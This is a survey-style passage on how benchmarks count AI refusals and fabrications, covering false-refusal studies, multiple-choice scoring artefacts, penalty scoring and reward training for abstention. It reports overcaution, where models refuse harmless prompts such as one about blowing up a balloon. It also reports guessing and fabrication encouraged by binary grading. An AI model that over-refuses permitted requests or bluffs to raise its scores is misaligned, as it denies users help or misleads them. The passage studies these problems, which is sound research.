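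In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues divide refusals into cases where a model cannot do what the user asks and cases where it should not. They split these two groups into 16 categories, based on earlier research and on refusals they found in public training data. Many of these categories match one of the standards above.

| Category | Type | Example | Standard that could justify the refusal |
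|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown information | Cannot | The result of a future event | The question has no answer |
| Invalid premise | Cannot | A self-contradictory question | The question has no answer |
| Missing context | Cannot | A request to fix code that the user has not supplied | The supplied text lacks the answer |
| Knowledge cutoff | Cannot | An event after the training text ends | The model does not know |
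| Skills | Cannot | A calculation too complex for the model | The model would have answered wrongly |
| Privacy | Should not | A person's private details | Answering would do harm |

Other categories fit none of the five standards. A model that can't produce pictures has to decline a request for one, even though the request is clear and harmless. Under "chain of command", a model declines because the developer's instructions forbid the task. For example, a bank's assistant instructed to discuss only banking can be right to decline a question about Einstein's birthday, even if it could answer correctly.

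The categories also overlap. Von Recum and colleagues give the example of a user asking for a graphic image from a model that cannot draw. The model cannot comply, and arguably should not. They conclude that no set of intuitive categories could avoid such overlap.

People often disagree about the category as well. Four annotators independently labelled 501 refusals. At least three of them chose the same category in more than 70% of cases, but all four agreed on a single label in only 27%. In 10.2% of cases they used four or more different categories. The sample deliberately included unusual refusals, so agreement on everyday ones is probably higher. The annotators disagreed partly because many replies gave no clear reason. If a model answers a request for Kalai's birthday with "I can't help with that", it may lack the date or may be treating it as private. Forcing an answer could show whether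 the model has the date, but not whether it should share it, which is a question about privacy.

Von Recum and colleagues classify the grounds for refusals without judging whether the refusals were appropriate, noting that such judgements vary with culture, law and personal views. Their taxonomy can therefore help a researcher choose the right standard, but someone must still judge whether a given refusal meets it.

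### Refusals of harmless requests

When a model refuses for safety reasons, it usually could have answered, and the question is whether it should have. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, show a model that refuses to explain how to blow up a house or how to blow up a balloon. The second refusal is false by any reasonable standard.

Kim and Kim trace some of these errors to the wording of training examples. They trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on the same dangerous requests but with different replies. One version was trained on replies that combined a stock phrase, such as an apology for being unable to help, with a reason for refusing. It complied with only 39% of the harmless prompts in XSTest-Safe. When the training replies kept the reasons but dropped the stock phrases, compliance rose to 71%. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% on one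 test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Kim and Kim infer that the stock phrases encourage a model to react to superficial cues, such as the words "blow up", instead of to what the user wants.

Refusal rates also depend heavily on the task. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models three harmless classification tasks and told them to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Black person or a Christian. On average, the models refused 1.4% of the time when judging whether one sentence followed from another, 5.6% when rating politeness and 14.7% when rating offensiveness. Refusal rates varied even more between models. On the offensiveness task, Qwen2.5-32B never refused, while Llama2-13B refused 87.4% of the time.

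The refusal rate also varied by persona, averaging 14.7% across models and tasks for a Black persona and 4.2% for an able-bodied one, although Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the choice of model and task had more influence. The newest models in the study date from 2024, and later Llama and Qwen models refused far less than earlier ones, so we can infer little about current systems from these averages. The researchers also counted every reply that opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" as a false refusal. Models sometimes use such phrases to explain that they need more context to judge a text, which could be a fair reason to decline.

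Someone has to decide which dangerous-looking prompts a model should answer. *FalseReject* used human annotators to pick out prompts that seem sensitive but that a model could answer safely with enough context. GPT-4.5 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet complied with fewer than half of them. A prompt entered the dataset only if at least one model had already refused it, so this result doesn't imply that these models refused anywhere near half of all harmless requests.

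Many of these prompts have both a safe and an unsafe reading, and a model can help with the safe one while leaving out anything harmful. *FalseReject* calls this "safe partial compliance" and reports a separate score that counts it as helpful. DeepSeek-R1's compliance rate was 87.5%, but its separate score was 99.7%, so nearly all of its apparent refusals were safe partial replies.

A model can easily achieve a low false refusal rate if it also answers dangerous requests, so researchers need to measure its responses to both harmful and harmless prompts. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests, models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but complied with only 78% to 84% of harmless prompts. Models refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination, but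 only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Developers now advertise lower false refusal rates for successive models, but according to a 2026 benchmark of biology prompts, no shared evidence supports these claims for scientific tasks. That benchmark is also called *RefusalBench*, but is separate from the work of the same name by Muhamed and colleagues.

### Do both kinds of refusal have the same basis inside a model?

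"I don't know" and "I can't help with that" may look alike because similar internal processes produce them. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these knowledge-based and safety-based refusals in six open models, using matched questions that differed mainly in whether the model should refuse and why. They found that the two types share a large internal component, while signals specific to each appear mainly in the last stages of processing. In those stages, knowledge-based refusals were associated with uncertainty and the availability of information, and safety-based refusals with law and privacy.

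A classifier trained to detect safety-based refusals from a model's internal state was also 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge-based ones. A classifier trained on knowledge-based refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety-based ones, not far above the 50% expected from chance. Son and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that general refusal training may affect both kinds, so training a model to refuse harmful requests could also change how often it outputs "I don't know".

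Their evidence comes from 213 sets of four short questions, and they kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. The knowledge-based questions mostly concerned people or things that do not exist. Refusing to give an invented person's phone number may involve a different process from refusing to give a real birthday that the model never learned. The sample also largely lacks borderline cases, where false refusals are most likely.

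## Which behaviours can each kind of test record?

A test that asks whether Kalai was born in July and accepts only "true" or "false" will record no refusals, however little the models know. This is a structural zero, which gives no information about any particular model because the test's format guarantees it for all of them. If a test does allow refusals, a zero means that the model never declined. Both zeros look the same in a table of results, so a reader has to know how the test works to tell them apart.

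### Seven test formats

The table below covers seven common formats. "Possible" means the behaviour can occur and the results show it separately. "Impossible" means the test's design forces the count to zero. "Mixed" means the behaviour can occur but the results combine it with something else. The table assumes that each question has an answer and is asked once, and that only the final reply is kept. In the supplied-text row, some texts lack the answer.

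| Format | Correct answer | Fabrication | Justified refusal | False refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false | Mixed with lucky guesses | Mixed with other wrong answers | Impossible | Impossible |
| Multiple choice, no way to decline | Mixed with lucky guesses | Mixed with other wrong answers | Impossible | Impossible |
| Multiple choice with "don't know" | Mixed with lucky guesses | Mixed with other wrong answers | Mixed with false refusals | Mixed with justified refusals |
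| Multiple choice with "none of the above" | Mixed with lucky guesses | Mixed with other wrong answers | Impossible | Impossible |
| Short open answer | Possible (lucky guesses are rare) | Mixed with other wrong answers | Mixed with false refusals | Mixed with justified refusals |
| Question with a supplied text | Possible | Mixed with other wrong answers | Possible | Possible |
| Long free text | Possible, claim by claim | Mixed with other false claims | Mixed with silent omissions | Mixed with silent omissions |

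True-or-false questions and ordinary multiple-choice questions can't record justified or false refusals because every permitted reply is an answer. If a model ignores the instructions and writes "I can't tell", the tester must count that reply as an error, discard it or ask again. *ManagerBench* (2025) has models choose between two courses of action, A and B, one of which is always safe. Most models gave one of the two letters over 95% of the time, but a version of Gemini with limited room to reason gave neither 44.51% of the time. *ManagerBench* treats these replies as evaluation errors because inaction doesn't resolve the trade-off, and the 44.51% is visible only because the paper counts them separately.

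"None of the above" is an answer, not a refusal. A model that chooses it when asked for Kalai's birthday is claiming that he was not born on any of the listed dates. No option lets a model say that it doesn't know the date, so both refusal columns are structural zeros here too. If a model that doesn't know picks "none of the above", the test records a correct answer if the list omits his birthday and an error if the list includes it.

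Tests that offer a "don't know" option or accept open answers record refusals, but they don't distinguish justified refusals from false ones. SimpleQA's "not attempted" grade, for example, covers both. Telling them apart takes further evidence, such as a second pass that requires an answer. This is easier when the test supplies a text, because researchers can label in advance which texts contain the answer. If the text is the agreed standard, a refusal is false if the text contains the answer and justified if it doesn't.

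In long free text, a model can decline to give a fact without any sign that it did. If a user asks for a biography of Kalai and the reply doesn't mention his birthday, the model may have lacked the date, withheld it, or treated it as unimportant. A reply can also mix correct claims, invented claims and an admission of ignorance, so a single label for the whole reply loses most of the information. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) classes partial answers as a separate kind of declining and leaves open how to score them in long replies.

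No format records fabrication separately, because a wrong reply doesn't show what basis the model had for it. True-or-false and multiple-choice tests also have the problem that the test's author wrote all the false answers. A model can endorse 3 July if the test offers that date, but it can't invent a date of its own.

The table depends on four design choices: which questions the test includes, which replies it permits, how the software reads a reply, and how the grader scores it.

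### Questions with and without answers

SimpleQA can't show whether a model declines questions that have no answer, because almost all of its questions have known answers. Two models with identical SimpleQA results could respond differently to "Why did Einstein turn down his Nobel Prize?", with one inventing a reason and the other declining to give one.

A test made up only of unanswerable questions cannot record false refusals, because every refusal is justified. If a model is given 100 unanswerable questions and 100 that it can answer correctly, and it declines them all, it gets a perfect score on the unanswerable questions. Only the answerable ones reveal its 100 false refusals. If it instead answers all 200 and gets every answerable question right, only the unanswerable ones reveal that it never declines.

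Mixing the two kinds of question removes both gaps, provided that the results cover both. *AbstentionBench* labels each question by whether a model should abstain, so researchers can calculate precision (the share of a model's refusals that were justified) as well as abstention recall. In the example above, the model that declines all 200 questions has a recall of 100% but a precision of 50%. *AbstentionBench* concentrates on recall because it found that precision was generally high. That is reasonable for the models it tested, but researchers could not detect a model that declined everything from recall alone.

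Questions with and without answers may also differ in topic or difficulty, which could explain a difference in refusals. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* reduces this problem by pairing each query that the model should decline with a similar one that it should answer. Its test set has 128 pairs for each reason to abstain. The study runs every query three times and reports one rate for each kind of query.

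A test that mixes answerable and defective questions can still hide some justified refusals if it scores the two kinds by different rules. Muhamed and colleagues give credit for an answerable question only if the model gives an answer that scores at least 4 out of 5. For a defective question, the model must decline and identify the right category of defect. A model that rightly declines but names the wrong category therefore gets no credit, just like a model that answers. Their separate refusal rate does count these refusals, because it ignores correctness.

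### Permission to decline

If a test permits refusals without mentioning them, a low refusal count is technically a finding about the model, but it can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) added a line to its prompts naming the abstention reply and restricting the answer format. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, average abstention across several open models rose from 4% to 54%. With a rule that made answering worthwhile only if the model was at least 75% likely to be right, it rose from 20% to 91%.

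The added line did two things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of naming the reply. But an instruction that only restricted the format lowered abstention, which suggests that naming the reply mattered. The same models declined more than half the questions after one extra line, so a reader who saw only the 4% might wrongly conclude that they hardly ever decline.

### How the software reads a reply

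Even if a multiple-choice test lets a model answer freely, the software has to convert the reply into a recorded choice, and this step can also create a structural zero.

A multiple-choice answer can be scored by searching the reply for a letter, or by having a classifier read the whole reply and decide which option it supports, if any. A third method ignores the reply and uses the probabilities the model assigns to every possible first chunk of text. The software compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and records the letter with the highest. It records one of the four even if the model is far more likely to begin with "I cannot", so this method never records a refusal unless one of the options is itself a refusal.

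*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability method with the written replies of six models. One of its tests was MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. In the exam's "moral scenarios" section, Llama2-7b-Chat declined every question in writing, but the probability method still recorded a choice for each one and so showed none of the refusals.

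Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with survey questions about public issues, where refusals were common. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the choice with the highest probability differed from the written reply in 66.2% of cases, compared with 13.3% for the much larger 70b version. Refusals accounted for part of the mismatch, but the two methods also often recorded different choices. Wang and colleagues included "Refused" among the options they compared, which an earlier study had left out. Without that option, a test that would have recorded few refusals cannot record any.

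The scoring method also affects how many answers appear wrong. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that Gemma-7b-Inst's accuracy on MMLU was 30.2% when scored by first-token probabilities but 50.8% when scored by its written answers. If every reply that isn't correct counts as a fabrication, the scoring method alone changes the fabrication rate by about 20 percentage points. For Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2, the gap was only 0.4 points. All these models date from 2023 or early 2024, and the mismatch between the two methods may be very different today. But however much models improve, a test that only compares the probabilities of four answers can't record a refusal.

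Written replies can be misread too. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "don't know" and "can't". A manual check showed that this slightly overcounted them, partly because the search matched questions and answers about the song "Can't Hold Me Down".

### What a score of zero contains

Even after the software has recorded a reply, scoring can group different behaviours together. Under binary grading, a model that scores 60 out of 100 may have made up 40 answers, declined 40 questions or done some of each. Ravikumar lists four prominent benchmarks that give no credit for declining: MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), HumanEval (writing short programs) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). This scoring also gives models an incentive to guess.

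Mistakes in the answer key also distort scores. A model that repeats the labeller's mistake scores 1, while one that declines to answer or gives the true answer scores 0. Ravikumar, who cites a review that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU questions, understates the problem by arguing that declining a mislabelled question scores the same as repeating the mistake.

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing* gives hallucinations and refusals the same label. This suits its aim of finding a correct answer among several replies, since a refusal is as useless for that purpose as an error. The study also checked that refusals made up only a small proportion of the replies. However, the shared label cannot be used to count fabrications in a model that often refuses.

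Some scores of zero result from technical failures rather than fabrication or refusal. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, gives zero to blank and failed replies. In one run, 757 of 2,131 replies from a Ministral reasoning model, more than a third, scored zero because they contained no readable text. In another run, Claude Fable 5 left six questions blank after three attempts at each, and the reason isn't fully clear from the records.

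Counting refusals separately from malformed replies can change a model's measured failure rate. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests models as graders, including on the relevance of medical documents. In 1,000 requests for these relevance judgements, Claude Sonnet gave 583 verdicts, refused 249 times and produced 168 malformed replies. If the software counted refusals as malformed, the failure rate would be 41.7%. Among the 751 requests that Sonnet attempted, it was 22.4%.

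### Asking again, leaving out or marking wrong

A test may produce refusals that researchers don't want in the final results. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 30. If it had to answer those 30, it would get 12 right and 18 wrong. Its reported error rate depends on how the researchers handle the refusals.

| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Calculation | Error rate |
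|---|---|---|
| Report them separately | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Leave them out | 20 / 70 | 29% |
| Ask again until the model answers | (20 + 18) / 100 | 38% |
| Count them as wrong | (20 + 30) / 100 | 50% |

Counting refusals as wrong always gives the highest error rate. Asking the declined questions again gives a higher rate than leaving them out if the model does worse on them than on the questions it answered the first time. This is likely when a model declines because it is unsure, but not necessarily when it refuses on safety grounds.

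*Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2025) presents MaCBench, a benchmark of 779 multiple-choice and 374 numerical questions, almost all with images. When its software detected a refusal, it repeated the question up to five times before scoring the reply. If a model declines a question half the time and its tries are independent, it will decline all six times in only 1.6% of cases, so almost all its refusals would disappear from the results. A false refusal would become a correct answer, and a justified one would usually become an error, possibly a fabrication that the model had at first avoided.

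Refusals were common in parts of MaCBench. According to the 2024 preprint, GPT-4o declined 50% of the questions on laboratory safety and 49.5% of those on crystal symmetry, probably because of its safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 30% of those on crystal density, and the other two models never declined. The preprint doesn't specify whether these refusals were counted before or after the repeats, which makes GPT-4o's score of 25% on laboratory safety hard to interpret. GPT-4o was right on about half of the questions it answered if the refusals remained after the repeats and scored zero, but on only about a quarter if the repeats had replaced them with answers.

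In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to reply in a warmer tone and compared them with the originals. The warm versions were 7.43 percentage points more likely to answer wrongly, on average. The researchers used software to identify refusals by their wording, whether the model cited safety or lack of knowledge, and excluded them from every task except one on disinformation. In that task, a refusal counted as correct because the model was supposed to avoid promoting a conspiracy theory.

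Excluding refusals can bias this comparison if the two versions decline different questions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the study's preprint, lists 633 excluded replies to medical questions for the original Llama-70B and 50 for the warm version. If the original mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, excluding them lowers its error rate and exaggerates the harm done by warmth. For Mistral-small on trivia questions, the preprint lists 14 exclusions for the original and 147 for the warm version, which could make the harm look smaller. Because the imbalance goes in both directions, it probably doesn't explain the overall effect, but it could distort the result for a particular model and task.

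A fairer comparison uses only questions that both versions answered. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran paired tests on identical prompts, which should exclude questions that only one version answered, because a pair needs two answers. *JudgeSense* made the same kind of check by repeating its analysis on the 187 of 250 items that all three of its graders had judged under both wordings of the prompt, and the results barely changed.

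Sozer, Sahin and colleagues (2025) counted refusals as wrong when they compared models directly in *Do LLMs Have 'the Eye' for MRI?*. They showed GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok 35,711 slices from the brain scans of 500 patients and asked whether each slice showed any pathology. After three attempts, GPT-4o still had not answered for 10,006 slices (28.02%), while the other two models answered every time. They also report GPT-4o's accuracy on only the slices it answered, so readers can calculate how many of its answers were wrong.

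| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of slices answered | 74.3% | 74.5% | 65.6% |
| Correct, as a share of all slices | 53.5% | 74.5% | 65.6% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all slices | 18.5% | 25.5% | 34.4% |
| Refused, as a share of all slices | 28.0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o's error rate is 46.5% if refusals count as wrong, the highest of the three models, and 25.7% if refusals are left out, almost level with Gemini. It gave a wrong answer for 18.5% of all slices, the lowest share of the three. On the slices that GPT-4o answered, Gemini was slightly better at separating normal from abnormal images, and all three models were weak, so GPT-4o's low share of wrong answers doesn't mean that it was better at reading scans.

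*JMed48k* counts refusals as wrong, with good reason, so that every model is scored on the same number of questions and none can raise its accuracy by declining the hard ones. Sozer and colleagues acknowledge that this can unfairly penalise GPT-4o, so they give both figures where possible. Neither figure shows how many of the refusals were justified. GPT-4o's stated reason was sometimes ethics and sometimes an inability to decide, and it could change between attempts at the same slice, so Sozer and colleagues could not analyse the refusals systematically by reason.

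## Why does a test without a "don't know" option force guessing?

A test can force guessing through its format or its scoring. True-or-false questions do so through their format, because a model can only reply "true" or "false". An open question lets the model write "I don't know", but if that reply earns no more than a wrong answer, declining can only lower the model's score.

Adding a "don't know" option to a true-or-false test lets a model decline to answer, but if the option earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, the model still gets its best score by never choosing it. Penalizing errors doesn't stop guessing either if the test has no such option, because the model has to pick an answer however large the penalty is.

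A closed format forces guessing more strongly than scoring does, because any model that follows the instructions has to answer. Scoring affects a model's behaviour only through some link to the score, such as its training, its developer's choice of which version to release, or a prompt that explains the rules. Without such a link, the model can decline to answer and score zero.

### What a guess is worth

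Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. Under binary grading, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, so answering earns p points on average. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is above zero, and an equal one when p is zero.

Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. It holds whatever the test-taker believes about which replies the grader will accept, as long as the grader accepts at least one reply that isn't an abstention. Since the number of plausible replies is finite, at least one of them must have some chance of being accepted, and that reply has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The proof assumes nothing about how the model works, so it also applies to models that search the web. If the search finds nothing useful, a guess still has a higher expected score than an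 abstention. The proof doesn't cover questions where every reply scores 0, but guessing and abstaining tie on those, so the model still has no reason to abstain.

A blind guess among C possible answers scores 1/C of a point on average, so guessing gains less when there are more possible answers. Suppose a model can correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions and guesses blindly on the other 400. Guessing adds about 200 points if the questions are true-or-false and 100 if they have four options, but only about 1 if the answers are birthdays. Even if the model could narrow each birthday down to the right season, guessing would add only 4 or 5 points.

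Ravikumar also works out the expected score of an attempt on the four benchmarks he lists as giving no credit for declining. On MMLU and HellaSwag, which have four options per question, a uniform guess scores 0.25 on average and an abstention scores 0, so guessing raises the expected score even for a model that knows nothing. On HumanEval and GSM8K, which have no options to pick from, an attempt scores at least 0, but guessing raises the expected score only if the model has some relevant ability.

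On open questions, a model can gain a little accuracy while making many more errors, as in OpenAI's SimpleQA example. Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison without stating a scoring rule. The accuracy of o4-mini was 4.6 points higher than that of the newer GPT-5-mini, so a table that lists only accuracy ranks o4-mini first, but its error rate was 56 points higher, or about 12 extra errors for each extra correct answer.

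### How large a penalty deters a guess?

An error penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, and abstaining still earns 0. Answering is better when

p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p(1 + L) > L, or p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 1/2, a penalty of 3 gives 3/4, and a penalty of 9 gives 9/10. The table shows the average score for answering at four levels of p. A negative average means the model should abstain.

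| Penalty L | Threshold t | p = 0.25 | p = 0.60 | p = 0.80 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.00 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −6.50 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth giving if an error loses 1 point, but not if it loses 3. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.

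A test can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, just as with a penalty of 3. Ravikumar gives the formula for any three rewards:

t = (reward for abstaining − reward for an error) / (reward for a correct answer − reward for an error)

Examiners used penalties of this kind on people long before anyone tested language models. The method is usually called formula scoring, and its classic version deducts 1/(C − 1) of a point for each wrong answer to a question with C options. The SAT, the American college admissions test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option question. A blind guess on such a question is right one time in five, so it earns 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0 points on average. Examiners also use the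 deduction to correct for guessing when they estimate how much a candidate knows.

The classic penalty makes a blind guess break even, but it doesn't discourage an informed one. Putting L = 1/(C − 1) into the formula gives t = 1/C, which is the chance of a blind guess being right. A candidate who can rule out one of five options has a 1/4 chance of being right and gains 1/16 of a point on average by guessing. On a four-option question, a tester who wants answers only from candidates who are at least 75% sure needs a penalty of 3, which is nine times the classic penalty of 1/3.

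Kalai and colleagues list several exams that penalise wrong answers or used to, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. They stress that these exams state the penalty in their instructions, so candidates can work out when a guess is worthwhile. A penalty missing from a model's instructions can still change its score, but it can't affect how the model answers.

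In computing, the idea goes back to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition, the classification of inputs such as printed characters. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for deciding when a system should reject an input instead of classifying it. The system works out the probability of each class and rejects the input if the highest probability is below a threshold, which depends on the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. If a rejection has no penalty and an error has a penalty of L, this is the threshold t derived above.

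Chow's rule also shows why a small penalty may have no effect. With C options, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 1/C, so a threshold at or below 1/C never leads to a rejection. A penalty of 1/(C − 1) or less therefore gives a model no reason to choose "don't know", however little it knows.

The rule works only if the model's probability estimates are accurate. Suppose a model gives its answers a 90% chance of being right, but only 60% of them are. With a penalty of 3, it answers when it should abstain and loses an average of 0.6 points per question. The penalty makes abstaining the better choice when an answer is too likely to be wrong, but it doesn't make the model's estimates accurate.

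### How common is binary grading?

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined how ten influential benchmarks from four public leaderboards treat uncertainty. Five came from HELM Capabilities and six from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with three appearing on both. The other two were SWE-bench, which asks models to fix faults in software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each of these two has its own leaderboard.

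| Scoring method | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
| Multiple choice or exact match | BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| Equivalence to a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | None |
| Multiple choice or equivalence | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Automatic checks that a text follows instructions | IFEval | None |
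| Tests run on the repaired software | SWE-bench | None |
| Rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading, although IFEval combines several right-or-wrong checks into one score. GPQA and MMLU-Pro force guessing through both their scoring and their format, which has no "don't know" option. SWE-bench forces it only through scoring. A model can report that it couldn't find the fault, but it gets the same score as one that submits a useless repair.

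WildBench, the exception, uses real conversations with users. Its scoring instructions assign 3 or 4 to replies that don't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to fair replies with some problems, which may include hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Several of these benchmarks also use a language model to grade replies. Kalai and colleagues warn that it may accept a wrong answer, which slightly raises the expected score for bluffing.

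Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain that this can't replace a fabrication rate, because a model that always invents an answer and states 0% confidence has no calibration error, while a model that is always right and states 0% confidence has the largest possible error.

The ten benchmarks are a small sample chosen for their influence, so nine out of ten is not an estimate for language-model tests in general. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, and some accept "I don't know". BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions where that is the correct answer, such as which of two people planted a bomb when the text gives no evidence against either.

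The survey also predates some changes. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025, and Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. According to Ravikumar, the AA-Omniscience index applies the same penalty, and only three of the 36 models in its 2025 paper scored above zero.

Ravikumar also shows how a penalty for wrong answers would reorder SimpleQA results from 2024. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and declined 1.0%, while Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% correctly and declined 75.3%. On accuracy, GPT-4o ranked second of eight models and Claude 3 Haiku ranked last. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-4o fell to sixth with a score of −22.6, and Claude 3 Haiku rose to fifth with −14.5.

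A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and beaten all eight models. To score above zero with a penalty of 1, a model must be right on more than half of the questions it attempts, and the best of the eight, o1-preview, was right on 47.0%. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so these scores are weak evidence about everyday use. But a model that never answers can still get the best penalised score, which is why Ravikumar wants leaderboards to publish scores for a range of penalties alongside the abstention rate.

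### Does the scoring make deployed models fabricate?

Binary grading can reward guessing without being the reason released models make things up. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing in the taxonomy of causes in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that binary grading gives models an incentive to fabricate and leads to overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues are more careful in their summary for OpenAI, writing that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing.

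Benchmark scores can affect a model in two ways. Developers may train the model on the benchmark's questions and reward it for correct answers, or they may use the scores to choose between versions they have already trained. Ravikumar cites an example of such training from Yin and colleagues (2026), who found that training a model to solve GSM8K's mathematics problems made it more likely to call software tools that weren't available. The training questions involved no tools, so Ravikumar infers that the model had learned a general habit of always producing an answer.

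#### Training with a reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewards change how often a model abstains. They trained two small open models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The questions came from MedMCQA, a collection of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option and told the models to choose it unless they were certain.

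The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the reward for abstaining varied between runs. The thresholds and equivalent penalties in the table follow from the formulas above.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold t | Equivalent penalty L | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 44.8% / 48.6% / 6.6% | 65.4% / 27.3% / 7.3% |
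| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 0.6 | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

The −0.5 setting is the most relevant to the causal claim. It is equivalent to the classic exam penalty for four options, under which a blind guess scores the same on average as abstaining and any better guess scores higher. Both models stopped abstaining in this setting, even though the prompt still included the instruction to choose "I don't know" unless certain. Qwen's share of wrong answers rose from 27.3% to 39.3%. Jha and colleagues did not test true binary grading, which would have rewarded guessing even more.

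Raising the reward had the opposite effect. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 65.4% to 48.0%. Correct answers fell by about as much as wrong ones, so roughly half of the additional refusals seem to have been false.

Granite's shift to total abstention is close to what the theory predicts for a model that can hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Without the "I don't know" option, it answered 46.8% of the questions correctly. If every answer had the same 47% chance of being right, the best policy would be to answer every question when the threshold is below 0.47 and none when it is above. Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% as the threshold rose from 0.375 to 0.5. It could still tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since about 71% of the answers it gave at a threshold of 0.5 were right.

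Granite did not learn to abstain on open mathematics problems from rewards alone. Before training, it abstained on only 0.03% of them, so training had almost no abstentions to reward. After training with a reward of −0.25, it answered 66% correctly and 34% wrongly, and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then added an earlier step, training Granite on MedMCQA examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems with a reward of −0.5, this version abstained on 39%, answered 35% correctly and got 26% wrong. Compared with the version that never abstained, its share of correct answers was 31 percentage points lower, while its share of wrong answers was only 8 points lower.

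These experiments support the view that rewards can make models start or stop abstaining, at least on multiple-choice questions. They are weaker evidence about commercial models, whose developers combine many kinds of training that may have conflicting effects. Jha and colleagues also evaluated on only about 100 questions, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

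#### Choosing models by their accuracy

Kalai and colleagues examined how scores affect the choice between versions of a model with and without a consistency check. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether their two answers agreed. If the answers disagreed, the system replaced them with "I don't know". The check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9% and its correct answers from 71% to 61%. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% and its correct answers from 49% to 42%. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also gave fewer wrong answers and fewer correct ones.

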